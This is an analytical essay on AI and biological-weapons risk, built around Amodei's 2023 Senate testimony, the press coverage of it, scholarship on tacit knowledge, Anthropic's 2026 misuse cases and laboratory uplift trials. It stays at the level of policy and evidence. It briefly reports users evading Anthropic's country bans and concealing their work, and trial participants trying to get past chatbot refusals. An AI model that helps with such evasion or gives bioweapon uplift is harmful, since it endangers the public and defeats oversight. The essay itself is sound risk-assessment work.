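Senators of both parties wanted Congress to regulate AI, but Richard Blumenthal was the only senator who talked about biological weapons. Bartz reported for Reuters that Democrats and Republicans had expressed alarm about malevolent uses of AI, "focusing on the possibility" of a biological attack. The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record supports the claim that both parties were alarmed much better than the claim that they focused on a biological attack. Although Amodei had centred his opening statement on biology, no senator mentioned the subject in the first round of questions.

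### Blumenthal

Blumenthal brought up biology in his opening remarks, before Amodei had spoken. He said that the image of a machine out of control, perhaps creating "pandemic-grade viruses", gripped people, and that the witnesses' written statements had reinforced such nightmares. He added that "a number of you" expected the most severe biological dangers in two years, and that they might come sooner. But only Amodei had given a date, and two years was the shortest time in his range.

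Amodei had warned about people using AI to make weapons. When Blumenthal returned to the subject in the second round, he asked instead about a "superhuman AI" that might develop a pandemic virus "on its own" or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply. He suggested that all three witnesses thought such a system was perhaps a couple of years away. Amodei distinguished the two dangers, saying he expected the biological risks in two to three years and truly autonomous models some time later, though it "might not be a whole lot more". Lawmakers need that distinction because closing an account stops a human user but not a system that acts on its own.

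Blumenthal's last question about biology concerned the qualifications of the people who test models. No one asked Amodei how Claude's answers compared with what a search engine could find, although that was the biggest gap in the evidence.

Most of the remedies Blumenthal discussed would apply to any dangerous system. He wanted a regulator with real powers, "a cop on the AI beat". He also wanted private citizens to be able to sue, because agencies often become captives of the industries they oversee. He asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as they do in aviation, and whether the law should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a way to shut a system down. The witnesses supported compulsory reporting, and Amodei thought the brakes made sense. He said that tests would ideally catch every danger before release, but the science was so young that a system would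 eventually pass its tests and turn out to be unsafe.

The next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published a summary titled *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. It has headings on elections, rogue AI, national security and three other subjects, but none on biological weapons. The office quoted Amodei on "truly autonomous models" but left out the biological risks he mentioned in the same sentence.

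### Hawley

Hawley never mentioned biological weapons. He listed national security as one of four priorities in his opening statement, but when he reached it he asked about computer chips.

Hawley began by asking who controlled Anthropic. After Amodei confirmed the rough size of Google's stake, Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this wasn't happening then and wouldn't speak for the future. Hawley imagined a model that held the files of millions of voters and knew which arguments would persuade each of them. When Amodei explained that Anthropic trained Claude not to produce misinformation, Hawley asked whether the company also told it "not to help massive companies make a profit". He said that what counted as ethical depended on who controlled the technology. He was alarmed mostly about large technology companies, including Google. For him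 the "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and behaved like governments.

In the second round, Hawley took up Amodei's first recommendation, to secure the AI supply chain, which Amodei had made partly to keep the technology away from bad actors. Hawley asked where the chips came from, whether the United States should restrict Chinese components, and how an invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Amodei suggested thinking "in the other direction", about where American technology might end up, and gave the example of a criminal group stealing a model. Hawley then argued for separating American supply chains from China's.

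He then turned to the contractors in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT, and read out their average pay of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. Amodei replied that constitutional AI reduced the need for such work, and that he believed more than 75 per cent of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada.

Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do right away. In response, Amodei made his most urgent statement about biology, in which he named 2025 and 2026. Hawley called the witnesses' answers "really helpful" and moved on to whether Americans should have property rights in their personal data.

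### Klobuchar, Blackburn and Ossoff

Amy Klobuchar agreed that it was time to act, and feared that delay would lead to partisanship and then to inaction. She wanted to protect voters from faked videos of politicians, and doubted that a small label at the end of a video would be enough. She also asked about telephone scams, a federal right to control one's own name, image and voice, and researchers' access to data from social media companies. Russell told her that he had spent three years negotiating for such data with one large platform, which then backed out. Gold (2026) later reported, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that Klobuchar was working on an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune.

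Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, came closest to Amodei's reasoning but didn't apply it to biology. She said nobody had designed social media to harm children or connect them with drug dealers, but people had used it in ways its makers never expected, and Congress was now trying to deal with the harm. She asked Russell whether the AI industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. She spent the rest of her time on privacy and on her state's musicians and writers, telling the witnesses that the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

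Four of the eleven members spoke at the hearing, and one raised biological weapons. The official record lists Jon Ossoff as present, but the transcript contains no remarks by him. Blumenthal gave his colleagues two weeks to send the witnesses written questions, but the contents page of the published record lists none.

### Russell and Bengio

The other two witnesses, both professors, did not dispute Amodei's warning, but their agreement adds little independent evidence for it. Russell (2023) pointed out in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that all three witnesses had signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The panel included no sceptic and no biosecurity specialist. Both professors cited the informal MIT classroom exercise in their written testimony as evidence that chatbots could give dangerous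 biological advice, and Russell called its result "disturbing". Amodei was the only witness whose organisation had studied the question at length.

Russell proposed a compulsory recall. He wrote that systems giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". A company would have to withdraw such a system until it could show that the system would never give that guidance again. A long withdrawal could put the company out of business, so it would have a strong reason to find out how its models worked. Russell thought that public research alone could not achieve this, because private investment in companies trying to build human-level AI was about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic science. He expected developers to object that preventing such behaviour was too hard, and told the senators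 that this was "no excuse".

Russell said the usual safety training made ChatGPT less likely to help with biological weapons but did not stop it entirely. If a single bad answer were enough for a recall, regulators might have had to withdraw every leading chatbot of 2023. A workable law would have to specify how useful an answer must be before it breaks the rule, and whether inspectors should test a model with its safeguards switched on, but no senator asked Russell about this.

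A recall also comes after release, which may be too late if someone has already used the system to prepare an attack. Amodei wanted compulsory tests before release, with recalls for cases the tests missed. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, remembered that many consumers ignored recalls of ordinary products. That would matter less for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers and can switch off, but the company can't switch off other people's copies of an open-weight model.

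In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio went further than Amodei in one respect, writing that people could already use AI systems as intentionally harmful tools and that AI was putting dangerous abilities within reach of "a much broader swath of non-experts and malicious actors". His wording is closer to Bartz's phrase about unskilled attackers than anything Amodei said at the hearing.

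Blumenthal suggested that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio was less certain, and said it could take a few years or a couple of decades because "research is impossible to predict". He was talking about AI that matches or surpasses people across most mental tasks, and gave no separate date for biological weapons. His answer therefore didn't contradict Amodei, who thought the biological danger would come before AI of that kind.

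Bengio estimated that good regulation could reduce the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He didn't explain how he had calculated this, and the figure doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse AI. He said such people would ignore the rules anyway, so he also wanted research on countermeasures. He said this would require specialists in national security, biological weapons, chemical weapons and AI to work together. He wanted to keep the work out of for-profit companies so that making money would not compete with defending humanity.

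He also thought that no country should do this research alone. Several laboratories in allied countries could try different approaches, and if one of the governments stopped being democratic, the others could carry on. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But basic safety rules would need to include China, because viruses cross borders. In his written testimony, he also proposed a measure for biology companies as well as AI developers: governments should monitor and restrict how biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms share sensitive data and create new or modified organisms.

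### "Bipartisan alarm" in the press

Bartz had some grounds for her Reuters headline, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Amodei's warning was the most specific and frightening thing anyone said that afternoon, the chair repeated it, and the Republicans who spoke were as worried about AI as the Democrats. At the end, Blumenthal praised the "bipartisan unanimity" in the room, but he was referring to the need for federal guidance. *The Future is Here* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also described the unanimity as being about regulating AI.

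The only Republican Bartz quoted was Hawley, on making sure that AI was "actually good for the American people". He had said this just after listing his priorities, with workers first. She also quoted Blumenthal as saying that the experts building AI "are warning of human extinction". Blumenthal did mention extinction, but the quoted sentence isn't in the official transcript. Bartz may have used a prepared text. Investing.com's copy of her story was first published at 4:36 p.m., which, if that is Washington time, was 46 minutes before the hearing ended.

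Later versions made the claim stronger. Reuters' *Alarmed by AI's potential, US Senate to summon experts* (2023), which covered plans for more hearings that year, said simply that senators of both parties had voiced alarm about AI's "potential use to create a biological weapon". The Turkish broadcaster TRT World reworked the original story under the headline *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI that could cause human extinction* (2023), although Blumenthal had called extinction a possible result of AI in general.

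Some American outlets were more careful about who had given the warning. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* correctly attributed it to the witnesses. The article, which also appeared in the Press Herald, covered Hawley's fear of a monopoly and noted that some researchers rejected the witnesses' timelines for "supersmart" AI. The Washington Times (2023) named Anthropic as the source, but wrote that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", whereas Amodei had spoken of a substantial risk.

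Other reporters hardly treated it as a hearing about weapons. The Information headlined its article *Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship* and opened by calling the legislators "surprisingly up-to-date", citing Blumenthal's question about AutoGPT, software that lets a chatbot carry out tasks by itself, and Hawley's about the workers in Kenya. A TechCrunch story, which the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI excerpted as *AI leaders warn Senate of twin risks* (2023), opened with the dangers of regulating too slowly or too fast. IAPP's *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions*, written for privacy professionals, mentioned biological weapons only in a quotation from Russell. It said Amodei had divided the risks into short, medium and long term, but it left out his description of the medium-term risks, which he had come to talk about.

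## What has kept people from making biological weapons?

No one at the hearing challenged the first premise of Amodei's warning, that the difficulty of getting specialised knowledge helps protect people from biological attacks. The main rival account partly agrees with it. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University in Virginia, drew on long interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to argue that a lack of specialised expertise is the greatest obstacle to making biological weapons. But by expertise she mostly means skill that people build up over years of working together in a laboratory, whereas Amodei was talking about knowledge that a language model can put into words. If she is right, most of the barrier would remain even if a model supplied every missing fact.

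### Who has tried

Governments have had the most money and staff for making biological weapons, but few got far. The weapons analysts Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and no more than ten at any one time. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. The great exception was the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. As far as anyone knows, only the Soviet Union and the United States learned to spread biological agents on a large scale, and only Japan has used them on a large scale in war, against China during the Second World War.

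These programmes were secret, so the figures could be wrong. Cross and Carus point out that the Allies overestimated Germany's programme during the Second World War and that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet one near the end of the Cold War.

Attempts by smaller groups have been rarer still. In 1984 members of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made several hundred people ill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had tens of thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars. Its attempts at a biological attack in 1993 failed, and it used a chemical weapon to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US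 government. If so, an expert with access to a government laboratory carried out the deadliest of these biological attacks.

Cross and Carus know of no use of biological weapons since then. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Adalja (2015) recalled that a national commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. He attributed the prediction to the reasoning that science was reducing the skill an attacker needed and that the raw material was all around. Adalja had made the same argument in countless lectures, with a caveat about practical skill. No large biological attack had occurred by the end of 2013, which is a reason to be careful with the similar reasoning and similarly short deadline in Amodei's testimony.

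Still, a long period without an attack doesn't prove that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack were 5 per cent every year, 24 years without one would happen about 29 per cent of the time. Even at 10 per cent a year, it would happen about 8 per cent of the time. And because so few groups have tried, it is hard to tell from the record which barrier stopped the rest.

### Skill that people can't write down

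Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Scholars contrast it with explicit knowledge, which can be written in a manual, a scientific paper or a chatbot's answer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from cases in which people had the explicit knowledge but still could not do the work.

Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The Russian institute that designed it sent samples and about 400 pages of documents to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff were professionals with the backing of a state, but she said in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that they tried for two years to make the weapon and failed. The designers then came to work beside them, and it took three more years. Even then, the result differed from the original weapon.

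She gave two other examples of how slowly the expertise grows. A new Soviet institute, Vector, recruited some of the country's best virologists in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American programme, which began with no such teachers, told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

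The Stepnogorsk story can support more than one conclusion, however. The plant succeeded only after its staff could ask the designers questions. If the designers helped mainly by explaining what had gone wrong, a good enough language model could perhaps have done part of their job, but it couldn't have replaced them if they helped mainly by demonstrating things with their hands. The published history doesn't show which kind of help mattered more. State programmes also wanted dependable weapons for their armed forces, so the time they took may not be a good guide to how long a small group would need for a cruder attack.

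In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological weapons are hard to make because no one person holds all the necessary skill. She distinguishes an individual's personal skill, which its owner may not even notice, from a team's communal knowledge, which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits of work can also help people learn from one another or prevent it. She objects that most warnings about AI consider only the first stage of a weapons programme. Later stages require other specialists and someone to coordinate their work. A lone person with a chatbot might acquire some personal skill but would have no team or organisation.

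Secrecy makes all this harder. In an *International Security* article also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she found that poor management and restrictions on who could talk to whom had held back small programmes, including South Africa's and Aum Shinrikyo's, as well as large ones. A terrorist group has to work in secret, and if it keeps its members apart to avoid the police, they can't teach each other.

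She once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said of course they could. When she asked him to go through the process from beginning to end, he thought of something else they would have to know at each stage, and he finally admitted that it wasn't so simple. Former American scientists reacted the same way. Experts can easily forget how much they know, and an expert who reads a correct answer from a chatbot may overestimate what a novice could do with it. This matters for Amodei's evidence, which relied on biosecurity experts to judge how much a model's answers would help.

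### Materials and motive

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't think access to materials is the main barrier. She thinks policymakers came to see biological weapons as easy to make because they reasoned from nuclear weapons, which need a material that is rare, expensive and hard to hide. Ordinary biology laboratories use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme, so officials concluded that anyone who could buy it could build a weapon. She blames that assumption for decades of exaggerated warnings, including some about gene editing, before anyone worried about chatbots.

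She does support export controls, because a covert programme that has to buy from many sources loses time making everything work together. Like export controls, checks on orders for custom DNA limit access to materials rather than knowledge.

Many people who could acquire the skill have no wish to use it. According to Cross and Carus, few states have had programmes mainly because governments that looked into biological weapons usually found them of little military use. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned their development and possession since 1975, but Cross and Carus think states accepted the treaty largely because they were giving up so little. Terrorists also have easier ways to kill. The gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 needed no scientific training to murder 49 people, almost ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

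A lack of motive protects the public from most people, but not from a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which badly wanted a biological weapon and failed to make an effective one. An attacker needs motive, materials, skill and some organisation, so help with knowledge matters only to people who already have the rest, and there may be very few of them. Motive doesn't always come first, though. Cross and Carus, who doubt that new technology will start an arms race, accept that having a capability, or the prospect of one, can influence a government's intentions. The same could be true of a terrorist group that had dismissed biological weapons as hopeless.

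### Anthropic's reply

Amodei's company, Anthropic, answered the objection about tacit knowledge two years after the hearing, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It argued that a sufficiently advanced model differs from earlier sources of information because it can act as an assistant. The internet contains contradictory and misleading material, and a website can't help someone who gets stuck partway through an unfamiliar process. A model could direct a person to reliable sources, answer follow-up questions, and interpret results along the way. Anthropic thought it might also pass on know-how that had previously been tacit.

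That goes further than Amodei's testimony, which dealt with filling in missing steps. Anthropic now argued that a model could coach a person who got stuck, and it had some evidence of progress. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, Claude went from scoring below specialists to scoring comfortably above them within a year, even though the specialists were answering questions in their own fields. A written troubleshooting test is closer to coaching than a test of textbook facts. But whoever writes a test question has already noticed what matters and described it accurately, and a beginner in a laboratory may do neither.

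Anthropic also described a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which eight people attempted basic, harmless tasks. Those who had Claude did no better than those who had only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many people had suggested, though it acknowledged that the study was very small and the tasks fairly simple. If beginners can manage without much tacit knowledge, the barrier Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes is lower than she thinks. But if they can also manage with only the internet, Claude hasn't added anything.

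The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier could create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey think people and language models can put into words most of what a technical project needs. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who succeeded in the complicated chemistry of making a bomb. His success shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but chemicals are more predictable than living things, which is why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers biology a harder case. Brent and McKelvey also judged that models from 2024 could guide a motivated user. They based this on their own conversations with the models, which don't show how well someone without their training would have done.

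Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects the argument about coaching. She writes that a person with no background in the subject can't tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions are explicit knowledge, which doesn't give anyone manual skill or the judgement to adapt a method to a different laboratory. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to test its suggestions.

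Her point about bad advice was stronger in 2023, when models were right only some of the time, than it is now, because people have much less need to check advice that is nearly always right. Her point about hands-on skill doesn't depend on how accurate the models are, and no written test can refute it.

### What would favour each side

A controlled trial in a real laboratory can test part of the dispute by having novices attempt harmless tasks that require practical skill, some with a model's help and some without. If both groups fail, that supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that experience is essential. If only the group with the model succeeds, coaching can replace at least some of that experience, and Anthropic's argument is much stronger. If both succeed, tacit knowledge wasn't much of a barrier for those tasks, and AI made little difference. Whether the benefit grows with newer models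 also matters, because Amodei's extrapolation assumed it would. Researchers have since run larger trials of this kind.

Even a very good trial would not test organisation, secrecy or motive, because the organisers provide the laboratory and the volunteers have nothing to hide. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would like researchers to spend time with scientists who use AI in their ordinary work and record what it helps with, where it fails and how the scientists deal with the failures. One telling sign would be a laboratory using AI to reproduce another laboratory's difficult work much faster than usual and without a visit from the people who did it first, something the staff at Stepnogorsk could not do.

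Evidence about real attackers is harder to find. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026), who both have long experience of American weapons policy, complain that worst-case scenarios about AI have crowded out data on actual incidents. They accept that the concerns about AI "may be valid", but don't want them to displace attention from the weapons that states already have. They point to a University of Maryland database on attempts by non-state groups to acquire or use unconventional weapons. It lost its government funding in 2024, and they suggest that private companies help pay for such work. A rise in serious attempts by people without scientific training would strongly support Amodei's warning if there were evidence that a model had got them further than earlier plotters. It would count against the warning if failed plots looked much the same after capable models had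 been in wide use for years.

### The accounts Anthropic banned in 2026

AI companies can see some of this activity themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. Its biology section describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first evidence from any private company of possible misuse of its platform for that purpose.

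The users in all five cases were "working scientists", and Anthropic said it was not asserting that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. Their research was dual-use, meaning it could be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic said the users had evaded its ban on customers in certain countries and had tried to hide what they were doing. It began investigating one case because of the subject of a request and because a military research institute was to carry out the work. Other cases involved state research programmes.

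None of that shows that a weapons programme exists. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell its service has an ordinary reason to disguise where a request comes from, and armies also pay for research on vaccines. But asking the scientists might not reveal whether they are working on weapons. Anthropic said the Soviet programme had employed thousands of researchers who weren't told its real purpose and believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

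Claude's help varied. In one case, Anthropic judged that older, weaker models had given the user mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and that the uplift was limited. In another, Claude drafted a complete application for research funding in about an hour. This saved the applicants time, but the application described a laboratory and expertise they already had.

Several headlines also used the word "blocked" for different actions. In one case, Anthropic's filter stopped a request, which led to an investigation. In others, Claude had already done a good deal of work before the company banned the accounts. In two cases, Anthropic gave the users' location, rather than their work in biology, as the reason for the ban. One operator was back within days. Anthropic had built the filter mainly to keep novices from getting information about known weapons. It concluded that a filter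 alone can't separate good uses from bad ones when the user is a specialist whose intentions are unknown.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity it associated with institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 separate research efforts and described most of them as ordinary civilian science. The company took its cases as evidence that scientists connected with such states were using Claude for significant dual-use research and working hard to keep their access, but not as evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat.

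Some of the press coverage was more dramatic. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, referred to "several potential plots", but also explained that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Volz quoted Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, who said of the work at the military institute, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

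McPhillips made two mistakes in CNN's report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. She described all 35 or so research efforts as potentially concerning and left out that most were ordinary science. She also quoted Anthropic's line that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", which Anthropic wrote about computer hacking. In a story about biological weapons, the line seems to confirm the 2023 warning about unskilled people.

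Two outside experts who had reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication commented in Volz's story. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. His description was much firmer than Anthropic's own, and the company had published nothing that would let a reader check it. Weber wanted companies to limit the most capable biology tools to trusted researchers. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases were real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Volz quoted no expert who doubted that interpretation.

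The users in the five cases were scientists, which is the most important fact about the cases for the claim Amodei made in 2023. They already had the training, colleagues and institutions that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says a novice lacks, and she has never denied that AI might help scientists like them. The cases fit the worry that AI could speed up state programmes better than the worry that it could give more of the public the ability to attack. They could fit Amodei's warning as far as it covers trained biologists working outside their speciality, but they don't support the idea of "unskilled" attackers in Bartz's story.

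The five cases also don't rule out attempts by novices. Anthropic chose them as illustrations and published no count of attempts by people without training. It can investigate only activity on its own models, so it would not see someone running an open-weight model on a private computer.

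## Does AI help untrained people do laboratory biology?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with access to mid-2025 AI models were no more likely to complete the main tasks than novices who had only the internet. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. AI has helped novices much more with biology problems they can solve at a computer.

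### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled trial. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with the internet and AI models and the other with only the internet. If volunteers could choose their group, the most determined might all pick AI, and researchers could mistake the effect of their determination for help from the model. With enough volunteers, random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups.

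Researchers can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute task. In some trials, people write a plan or answer questions, and experts mark the results, ideally without knowing who used AI. In others, people attempt harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Written tests are quicker and cheaper, but only laboratory work can show whether people can act on a model's advice.

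The researchers then calculate the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found if AI had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, or one in 20. Any other result is a null result, which people often mistake for proof that there is no effect.

Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of finishing a hard task, from 5 to 10 per cent. In a trial with 80 people in each group, typically four would succeed without AI and eight with it. Chance alone would give the AI group a lead that large nearly one time in five, so the researchers would have to report no significant difference. With 800 people in each group, 40 would typically succeed without AI and 80 with it, and chance alone would produce such a lead only about one time in 10,000. The difficulty of the task also matters. If AI doubled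 the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent, 80 people in each group would be more than enough to detect the effect.

### The first trials, in January 2024

RAND tested the chatbots of summer 2023, the kind of models Amodei had described to the Senate. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three researchers play malicious groups. In the main comparison, 12 teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Eight experts in biology or security rated how workable the plans were on a nine-point scale.

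The plans written with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and those written without one scored 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), but with only four teams in the comparison group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

A team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added a team with long experience of language models, and its plan got the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the members' careful reading of published research. The team's lead may be exaggerated, because fewer experts marked its plan and they didn't hold the round of discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Two further teams knew little about either biology or language models, and came last and third from last among all 15. They were the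 closest in the trial to the "unskilled" attackers in the Reuters story. A chatbot clearly didn't turn them into experts, but RAND had no similar team without one, so it's unknown whether the chatbot helped them.

One of the two chatbots refused to answer so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The result therefore reflects the safeguards of 2023 as well as the models' capabilities. Amodei's written forecast was about models with weak safeguards or none.

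OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had tested Claude for Anthropic, set five written tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. Gryphon's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, co-wrote the report.

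On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant, though it noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison tested. OpenAI had set a stricter standard because making more comparisons increases the chance that one will pass the usual test by luck.

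Critics objected to that correction, as Walsh (2024) recounted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The correction is a normal precaution against false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that in a test for danger it may be worse to miss a real effect than to raise a false alarm. The people with GPT-4 also scored higher on almost every task. OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift", seems fair, and citing the trial as evidence of no uplift would be wrong.

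The results also don't show that experts gain more from AI than students do, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to overcome its refusals.

OpenAI also found that participants could get dangerous information from the internet more easily than it had expected, and it suspected that getting laboratory access and practical expertise would be bigger obstacles for an attacker than finding information. This makes Amodei's claim about knowledge that people can't find on Google harder to accept without evidence, but it doesn't refute him, because OpenAI's tasks may not have included the steps he meant.

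Walsh thought both organisations had overstated their findings. RAND had tested only planning, but concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. OpenAI had tested only whether people could find information. He also criticised OpenAI's marking because a person who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone with a nearly complete answer could score as badly as someone who knew nothing.

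### Small trials in 2025

By 2025, results on written tests had begun to show a clearer benefit from AI. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) describes small controlled studies in which people worked on written tasks about acquiring a biological weapon. Some participants were Anthropic employees and others came through an outside firm. Novices with the company's then newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better than those without a model. But even the best plan by someone with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

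A plan with one fatal error fails even if it is much better than the others, so a higher average score does not necessarily mean that anyone is closer to a weapon. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a malicious novice through the key practical steps, but its post doesn't give the number of participants or their scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten people, and that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly that May.

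In Anthropic's own 2024 laboratory pilot, participants who used Claude had no advantage. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a second pilot, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, with a result more favorable to AI. Ten employees who had never done laboratory biology attempted a harmless three-day task, getting bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five of them had access to ChatGPT o1.

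Three of the five volunteers with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a lead that large about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three people in the other group had finished by then, but their account of the separate attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the totals don't show how many in either group would have finished without that help.

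The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. While preparing it, they tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model didn't seem to make that mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues advised choosing a task that very few people can do without AI, because a trial can't detect any benefit from AI if almost everyone succeeds anyway. But a task can also be too hard to show a benefit, as in the largest trial, where almost everyone failed even with AI.

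### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial from late June to late August 2025. It assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally screen questions about dangerous biology, so the trial was closer than RAND's to the conditions of Amodei's written forecast.

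Most of the volunteers were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods, but many knew some theory because half came from biological subjects. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The volunteers had five tasks, which together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main ones were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and told the volunteers what to achieve, but not how. Volunteers could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

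Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three main tasks. This stopped them from choosing a more striking measure afterwards. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, and five of the 76 without it did.

| | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three main tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
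| Grew cells successfully, all volunteers | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

One more success in the AI group would have made the main result practically a tie. The trial had only nine successes, so its estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The researchers' 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

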